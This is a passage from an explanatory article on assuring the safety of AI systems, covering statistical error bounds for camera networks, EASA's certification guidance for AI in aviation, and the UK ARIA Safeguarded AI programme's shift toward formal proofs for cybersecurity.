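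A camera network's average error rate is enough for a system-level safety argument if the network's errors are independent of other failures. But heavy rain can obscure the camera's view and lengthen the braking distance at the same time. The argument then needs an error bound for the current image, because an average over all weather doesn't account for the two problems occurring together.

Bensalem and colleagues concede that this is weaker than a guarantee of no failures, which they consider infeasible in an uncertain environment. It also has the limits of testing, so statistical guarantees suit systems that are allowed to fail more often or that rely mainly on other safeguards.

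### What aviation regulators ask for

Conventional standards for aircraft software, such as DO-178, make developers trace the program back to written requirements. A trained network gets its behaviour from data instead, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes these standards as insufficient for such networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore developing its own framework.

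EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). Its March 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. The evidence EASA asks applicants for includes the following.

| Question | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Does the deployed program compute the verified function? | Proof or tests that conversion has preserved the model's properties, and an analysis of differences in hardware and software libraries |
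| Do the inputs match those in the certificate? | A defined range of operating conditions, test data that cover all of it, and monitoring in use |
| Does the network withstand disturbances? | Checks of stability under sensor noise, and of robustness in conditions such as snow and fog |

EASA expects that applicants will probably need formal methods to show that conversion has preserved a model's properties. It also notes that existing hardware guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, including unpredictable timing. EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded in their joint *IPC Project ForMuLA* that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some certification objectives. A proof is thus one piece of evidence in an application, alongside data management, testing, human oversight and monitoring.

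EASA released the latest version of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03, for comment in June 2026 and still described it as proposed in September 2026. It adds level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning. The binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

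### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the guaranteed-safe idea in practice with *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a world model and a specification.

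In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects continue. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

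The applications now focus on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proofs for real software and hardware. The stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so it does not confirm that the critics are right about world models. But it leaves the original claim about physical systems largely untested.

Software is a more favourable case, because engineers can describe a program and its permitted behaviour far more precisely than they can describe a city street. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by security experts. But a model of software can still leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

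AI agents may make such proofs much easier to produce. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a small, separate program can check each proof. EASA applies a similar principle to AI-based tools, which may not need separate approval if someone independently verifies all their output. People still have to decide whether the specification and the assumptions are right, and Ammann expects trust to depend more on these as proof becomes automatic. Her programme ends in late 2027. One open question she lists is how quickly AI-assisted proof can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.
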